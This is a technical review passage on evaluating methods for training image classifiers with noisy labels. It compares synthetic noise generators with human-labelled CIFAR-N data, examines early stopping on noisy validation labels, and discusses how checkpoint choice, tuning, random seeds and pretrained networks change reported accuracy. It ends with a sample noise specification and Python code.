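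Training with cross-entropy gives lower accuracy on human labels than on synthetic ones in one study and higher accuracy in the other. The studies use different synthetic noise. They probably also measure accuracy at different stages of training, since 86.7% accuracy with 40% wrong labels is hard to reach with cross-entropy once a network has memorised those labels.

On CIFAR-100, some recent methods do much worse with human labels than with artificial noise that depends on the image. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) introduces TRACE, an addition to methods that replace doubtful labels with predictions. TRACE assesses the reliability of the given label and its replacement separately. With TRACE added, three methods scored between 77.0% and 79.3% under 40% instance-dependent noise, but between 56.0% and 66.6% on CIFAR-100N, where the human labels have almost the same noise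 rate.

TRACE also helped less with human errors than with symmetric noise. Among mislabelled images that it had marked as suspicious, it raised the share of correct replacement labels from 72.9% to 84.7% under 50% symmetric noise, but only from 59.7% to 60.4% on the human-labelled CIFAR-100N. A test with symmetric noise alone would have greatly overstated how well TRACE corrects human mistakes.

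### Generating noise that depends on the image

Several generators try to make artificial noise more realistic by giving each image its own label probabilities. One common approach uses random numbers:

1. Draw a flip rate for each image from a bell curve centred on the nominal noise rate.
2. Multiply the image's pixel values by a random matrix belonging to its true class, which gives a score for every wrong class.
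3. Convert these scores into probabilities that add up to the image's flip rate, and give the rest of the probability to the true class.
4. Draw the label.

Similar images get similar scores, so the noise depends on the image. But the random matrix is unrelated to what people see, and it can change a cat's label to "truck" as easily as to "dog". The flip rate also doesn't depend on how hard the image is to recognise. This noise should behave much like symmetric noise, which may be why the two 40% columns of Hu and Ma are so similar.

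Other generators use more information about the images. Wei and colleagues describe one that mislabels images more often when they lie near the boundary between two classes, and another that gives different groups of images different noise rates. A third approach trains several imperfect classifiers and treats their predictions as if they were labels from human raters. The experimenter controls the noise rate by making the classifiers better or worse.

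The names of instance-dependent recipes are as unreliable as those of the simpler ones. Wei and colleagues describe "part-dependent" noise as a combination of transition matrices for different parts of an image. *Drainage* uses the same name for noise based on a network's prediction errors. Two papers that both report 40% instance-dependent noise may therefore have used quite different labels.

### Labels from degraded images

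*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, June 2026) introduces CILN, a benchmark that creates label errors by making pictures harder to recognise. For CIFAR-10, it applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and low contrast, each at three strengths. Four image classifiers of different designs then label the damaged pictures. For each image, the benchmark picks one classifier at random and uses its answer as the training label. Across the 45 resulting settings, between 8% and 75% of the labels are wrong.

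Islam and colleagues compared these labels with PL-IDN, an existing benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged pictures. The table gives test accuracy for networks trained on the original, undamaged images:

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | *Co-teaching* | *DivideMix* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect raters | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
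| Imperfect raters | 19.4% | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Imperfect raters | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

At low and medium noise rates, the source of the errors hardly matters. At a noise rate of about 48%, *Co-teaching* beats ordinary training when the labels come from imperfect raters, but falls about 16 points behind when they come from damaged pictures.

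When images are damaged, those from many classes tend to get the same label. Severe loss of contrast raises the share of images labelled "cat" by 19 percentage points, and only 26% of the images with that label show cats. With imperfect raters, the most inflated label's share rises by 8 points. Islam and colleagues argue that a wrong label can fit the damaged picture well, so its loss is low and *Co-teaching* keeps it.

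That explanation is incomplete, because *Co-teaching* also fails when the network is trained on only undamaged pictures. The pull towards one label may be enough to cause the failure, and an ordinary transition matrix could reproduce that pull. A comparison with synthetic labels that have the same matrix, like those Wei and colleagues used, would show whether the dependence on individual images matters, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

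The evidence about *DivideMix* is weaker. The method scores below ordinary training in every comparison, even with 11% wrong labels from imperfect raters, but it is among the strongest methods in most other studies. The implementation or its settings may not have suited the benchmark's smaller training sets.

It is also unclear whether human errors cause the same failure, because the published results conflict. Wei and colleagues found that *Co-teaching* beats cross-entropy by six points on the Worst labels, but Fan and Li list scores in which it trails by five.

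Mild image damage imitates human uncertainty fairly well. Islam and colleagues measured the distance between the classifiers' average label probabilities and the answers in CIFAR-10H, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different). With about 10% wrong labels, the distance was 0.13 for mild frost and 0.18 for imperfect raters. Severe damage produced labels much further from the human answers, but the CIFAR-10H participants never saw damaged pictures.

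### Whether to keep the simple recipes

Some researchers now test only on human labels. Du (2025) did so in *Step-E* because simple recipes only roughly approximate real errors. The method gradually drops the images with the highest losses, and it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100N from 43.3% to 50.4%. Training on clean labels gave 60.5%.

Du also acknowledges that the method could miss systematic errors that are easy to learn, because their losses would be low. Experimenters could measure this weakness separately with circular noise, which consists entirely of systematic errors, by raising the noise rate until the method fails. They can't isolate it with human labels, which mix systematic errors with careless ones.

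The true labels are known in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, as they are with the recipes. But the two datasets offer only a few fixed noise rates, up to about 40%. A recipe can produce any rate and as many fresh sets of errors as an experimenter wants, so repeated runs can show how much a score depends on chance. The proofs about symmetric losses and loss correction also require a known form of noise. Wei and colleagues criticise synthetic noise for missing real patterns, but they say its clean structure makes much of the statistical analysis possible.

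The main argument against relying on recipes is that they can make the wrong methods look good. In Hu and Ma's results, generalised cross-entropy beats cross-entropy by 24 points under 40% symmetric noise but by less than 14 on the Worst labels. Under asymmetric noise it is slightly worse than cross-entropy. One could not have predicted the size of its advantage on human labels from any of the recipes.

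Many researchers therefore test on both recipes and human labels. *Drainage* includes class-dependent flips, instance-dependent noise and the human labels of both datasets. Hu and Ma also combine recipes with human labels, as do Fan and Li. The most informative addition would be synthetic labels drawn from the transition matrix measured on the human labels. If a method does well on these synthetic labels but poorly on the human ones, the cause can't be the noise rate or the average confusion between classes, because the two sets of labels share both.

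## Experimental choices that change the reported accuracy

Two papers can test the same method with the same recipe and noise rate and still report very different accuracies. For *DivideMix* on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, *CA2C* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 57.8%, while Fan and Li list 76.9%. Most of this gap probably comes from the network, since *CA2C* uses one with seven layers and Fan and Li's comparison uses ResNet-18. The 19-point gap is larger than *CA2C*'s 11-point lead over *DivideMix* in its own experiments.

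### The epoch that supplies the score

Because memorisation lowers test accuracy late in training, the reported accuracy depends on which epoch it comes from. Some researchers report the highest accuracy that any epoch reaches on the clean test set, and others report the accuracy at the last epoch. Han and colleagues average the last ten epochs, which smooths out fluctuations between epochs but still includes the accuracy lost to memorisation.

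Whether a paper reports the best epoch or the average of the last ten matters most for methods that memorise noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 at a nominal 50% symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy peaks at 79.4% but averages 57.9% over the last ten epochs. Feng and colleagues list 94.6% for *DivideMix* in the same setting, and Fan and Li list 94.4%. These are probably the best-epoch and last-ten-epoch scores of the same original runs. If so, *DivideMix* leads cross-entropy by 15 points at the best epoch and by 37 points over the last ten.

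Reporting the best epoch also means using clean test labels to choose the model, which is impossible when all the available labels are noisy.

Even a small gap between best-epoch and last-epoch accuracy can hide an improvement. Fan and Li added TRACE to the RoLR method and tested it on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. RoLR alone scored 75.7% at its best epoch and 74.7% at its last, and the full version of TRACE raised these to 77.0% and 76.2%. A partial version, which changed only how much the method relies on the given labels, also reached 76.2% at its best epoch. Anyone comparing that score with the full version's last-epoch score would conclude that the other components add nothing.

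### Clean or noisy validation labels

To choose an epoch without using the test set, an experimenter can set aside some training images as a validation set. Toner and Storkey tested whether the labels of these images need to be clean. Their method, Noisy Early Stopping, works as follows:

1. Split the noisy data into a training set and a validation set.
2. After each epoch, measure accuracy on the noisy validation labels and save the network if it is the best so far.
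3. Stop after ten epochs without improvement and return to the saved network.

They compared this with the same procedure on clean validation labels and with a full run of 100 to 150 epochs. The experiments covered ten noisy datasets and six losses, with three runs each. These are the clean test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Loss | Symmetric 60%: full run | Symmetric 60%: noisy stopping | Symmetric 60%: clean stopping | Asymmetric 40%: full run | Asymmetric 40%: noisy stopping | Asymmetric 40%: clean stopping |
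|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *60%* | *60%* | *60%* | *20%* | *20%* | *20%* |
| Cross-entropy | 37.2 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Mean squared error | 34.5 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.2 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 38.7 | 68.8 | 67.7 | 85.6 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 54.4 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 89.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
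| Backward correction, true matrix | 42.3 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 76.9 |

Under symmetric noise, early stopping based on noisy validation labels recovers most of the accuracy that a full run loses. It also shrinks the measured advantage of a robust loss. Generalised cross-entropy beats ordinary cross-entropy by 27 points after a full run, but by 13 when early stopping uses noisy labels and 9 when it uses clean labels.

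Noisy stopping matched or beat clean stopping in 93% of the 60 combinations of dataset and loss. Toner and Storkey counted overlapping error ranges as a match, which is lenient because some of those ranges span several points.

Early stopping on noisy validation labels failed in several cases, including cross-entropy under symmetric noise, where it scored four points lower than early stopping on clean labels. The theory for symmetric noise assumes an unlimited validation set. At a 60% noise rate, a 3-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 1 point on the noisy labels, so chance errors matter more. With 9,000 validation images, the standard deviation of the noisy accuracy is about 0.5 points, equivalent to 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Some of this error cancels out when comparing epochs, because they are all evaluated on the same images.

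Under asymmetric noise, all six losses scored higher after a full run than with early stopping. This happened even with clean validation labels, so noise in the validation set cannot be the main cause. Early stopping probably ended training too soon because it waited only ten epochs for an improvement. Toner and Storkey themselves warn that accuracy can rise a second time late in training, particularly at low noise rates.

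#### Why it works beyond symmetric noise

Accuracy on noisy labels is guaranteed to rank networks correctly only when the noise is symmetric. Under circular noise, a network's accuracy on noisy labels can rise during training while its accuracy on clean labels falls, if more of its mistakes are predictions of the next class.

Noisy and clean accuracy can peak at different epochs only if one kind of mistake becomes more common while another becomes rarer. Toner and Storkey proved that the two peak at the same epoch if every kind of mistake becomes rarer up to that epoch and more common afterwards. The proof assumes that the classes don't overlap and that the noise is class-preserving.

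Toner and Storkey then checked whether real networks behave this way. On three MNIST classes with unequal flip rates, the two kinds of mistake were rarest at epochs 5 and 6. On five CIFAR classes with half the labels wrong, all four kinds were rarest at around the same time. They call this a partial explanation, since it doesn't account for why networks learn in this pattern.

On MNIST with asymmetric noise, noisy stopping matched clean stopping until the noise rate reached 33%. Above that rate, the noise is no longer class-preserving, and the two methods' scores diverged immediately.

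### Prior knowledge and tuning

Some methods receive information about the noise that would be unavailable outside an experiment. In the table above, forward and backward correction received the true transition matrix, while the other four losses did not. *Co-teaching* receives the noise rate and uses it to set the share of images it drops.

Han and colleagues varied that share on MNIST, which shows how much this information is worth:

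| Share dropped, relative to the noise rate | Circular 45% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 66.7 | 75.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.75 times | 77.9 | 82.0 | 96.3 |
| Equal | 87.6 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
| 1.25 times | 97.9 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| 1.5 times | 69.5 | 79.4 | 99.4 |

Estimating the circular noise rate at half its true value would lower accuracy by 21 points. In the same table, the best share of examples to drop is 1.25 times the noise rate in the two harder settings and 1.5 times in the easiest. Han and colleagues set the share equal to the noise rate in their main experiments, so a competing method tuned separately for each noise type and rate would have had an advantage.

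Sheng and colleagues designed *CA2C* to work without a known noise rate or a set of clean labels. It trains two networks on the noisy labels for a few epochs, then uses each network's predictions to train the other. For each image, the second network learns that the image belongs to one of the two classes to which the first assigns the highest probabilities, while the first learns that it belongs to none of the classes to which the second assigns the lowest.

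On CIFAR-100, this method scored 68.6% under 20% symmetric noise and 65.6% under 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 43.7% and 28.4% for *Co-teaching*. But it still has settings to choose, including the number of candidate classes. Sheng and colleagues found that two candidates gave the highest test accuracy under 20% symmetric noise. If they chose the number based on that result, they used clean labels to tune the method.

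Tuning doesn't always change accuracy much. Fan and Li kept the settings of TRACE fixed across recipes and noise rates. When they varied its two main settings on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, the last-epoch accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Separate tuning for each kind of noise, as in the benchmark of Pickler and colleagues, doesn't require clean labels. Li and colleagues chose their learning rate using a noisy tenth of the training set.

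### Random seeds and shared label files

The spread between repeated runs depends on what changes from one run to the next. Han and colleagues' code fixes the noise seed, so their five runs share the same wrong labels. Li and colleagues used five training seeds per setting. The share of wrong labels among the images they checked was identical in all five runs, which suggests that they also kept the labels fixed. When the labels are fixed, the spread reflects randomness in training but not in which labels the generator flipped.

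A shared file of noisy labels makes comparisons between methods more precise, because every method is trained on the same errors. CIFAR-10N provides such a file for human labels. Drawing new noisy labels for each run shows how much a score depends on the particular errors. Researchers can get both benefits by publishing several files and training every method on each one.

The number of runs matters too. Toner and Storkey's cross-entropy score with noisy stopping at 60% symmetric noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs. If two methods both vary that much, three runs of each cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 4 points.

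Fan and Li average results over three seeds but report no spread in their main CIFAR comparison. Adding TRACE improved each of four existing methods in all ten settings, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce 40 improvements out of 40. However, Fan and Li took other methods' scores from earlier papers. If these include the scores for the four methods without TRACE, differences in training could explain part of the gain.

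### Pretrained networks

The choice of network can affect accuracy more than the method for handling noise. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy reaches a final accuracy of 35.1% with the seven-layer network of Sheng and colleagues and 47.6% with the nine-layer network of Han and colleagues. In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported 84.8% with a small vision transformer and 85.1% with ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, both pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

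These models had no protection against noise, but their scores exceed 81.2%, the highest in Fan and Li's comparison for the same setting. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, however, the pretrained transformer scored 90.6%, well below the comparison's best of 97.4%. Pretraining probably helps more on CIFAR-100 because 500 images per class are too few to learn good features from scratch.

Pretraining doesn't prevent memorisation either. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, the transformer finished at 48.1% accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed the images their method flagged and trained again, accuracy rose to 94.7%.

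Feng et al. and *HamBR* also used pretrained networks in 2026. Their scores should be compared with a baseline that uses the same pretrained network, because almost any method would look good against older baselines trained from scratch.

### A complete noise specification

Even a detailed description of label noise can contain a mistake that readers cannot resolve. Toner and Storkey state that they flipped 60% of CIFAR-100 labels circularly within superclasses, yet report 70.6% accuracy for cross-entropy after a full training run. Patrini and colleagues got 17.1% in this setting, where most labels in each class are wrong. Toner and Storkey's labels probably contained less noise than stated, and a measured noise rate would show whether this is so.

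The following specification for an asymmetric experiment on CIFAR-10 avoids such doubts:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label order | Official numbering, from airplane (0) to truck (9) |
| Flips | Truck → automobile, bird → airplane, deer → horse, cat → dog, dog → cat |
| Matrix convention | Rows are true classes and columns are noisy labels |
| Matrix entries | Affected classes: 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 in the target column. Other classes: 1 on the diagonal |
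| Nominal rate | 40% of each affected class |
| Actual rate | 20%: exactly 2,000 labels in each of five classes, or 10,000 of 50,000 |
| Seeds | Five label files with noise seeds 0 to 4, and one training run per file with the matching training seed |
| Validation labels | 5,000 randomly chosen images with their noisy labels, excluded from training |
| Prior knowledge | The method receives neither the noise rate nor the matrix |
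| Tuning | Three learning rates, compared on noisy validation accuracy for this recipe and rate |
| Network | ResNet-18, trained from scratch for 200 epochs |
| Checkpoint rule | The epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy, with the last epoch reported beside it |
| Score | Mean and standard deviation of clean test accuracy over the five runs |

This code creates the labels for one file, where `labels` is an array of the original class numbers:

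```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
noisy = labels.copy()
for a, b in [(9, 1), (2, 0), (4, 7), (3, 5), (5, 3)]:
    flip = rng.choice(np.flatnonzero(labels == a), 2000, replace=False)
    noisy[flip] = b
assert (noisy != labels).sum() == 10000
```

The code selects images by their original labels, so it cannot flip a cat to "dog" and then back again. The last line stops the program if the number of wrong labels isn't 10,000. Because the 5,000 validation images are a random sample, the 45,000 images left for training contain about 9,000 wrong labels. The paper should also report the exact number.

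A seed reproduces the labels only if the images are in the same order and the random number generator works the same way. Publishing the five label files and the list of validation images for each means that others don't have to match these conditions.
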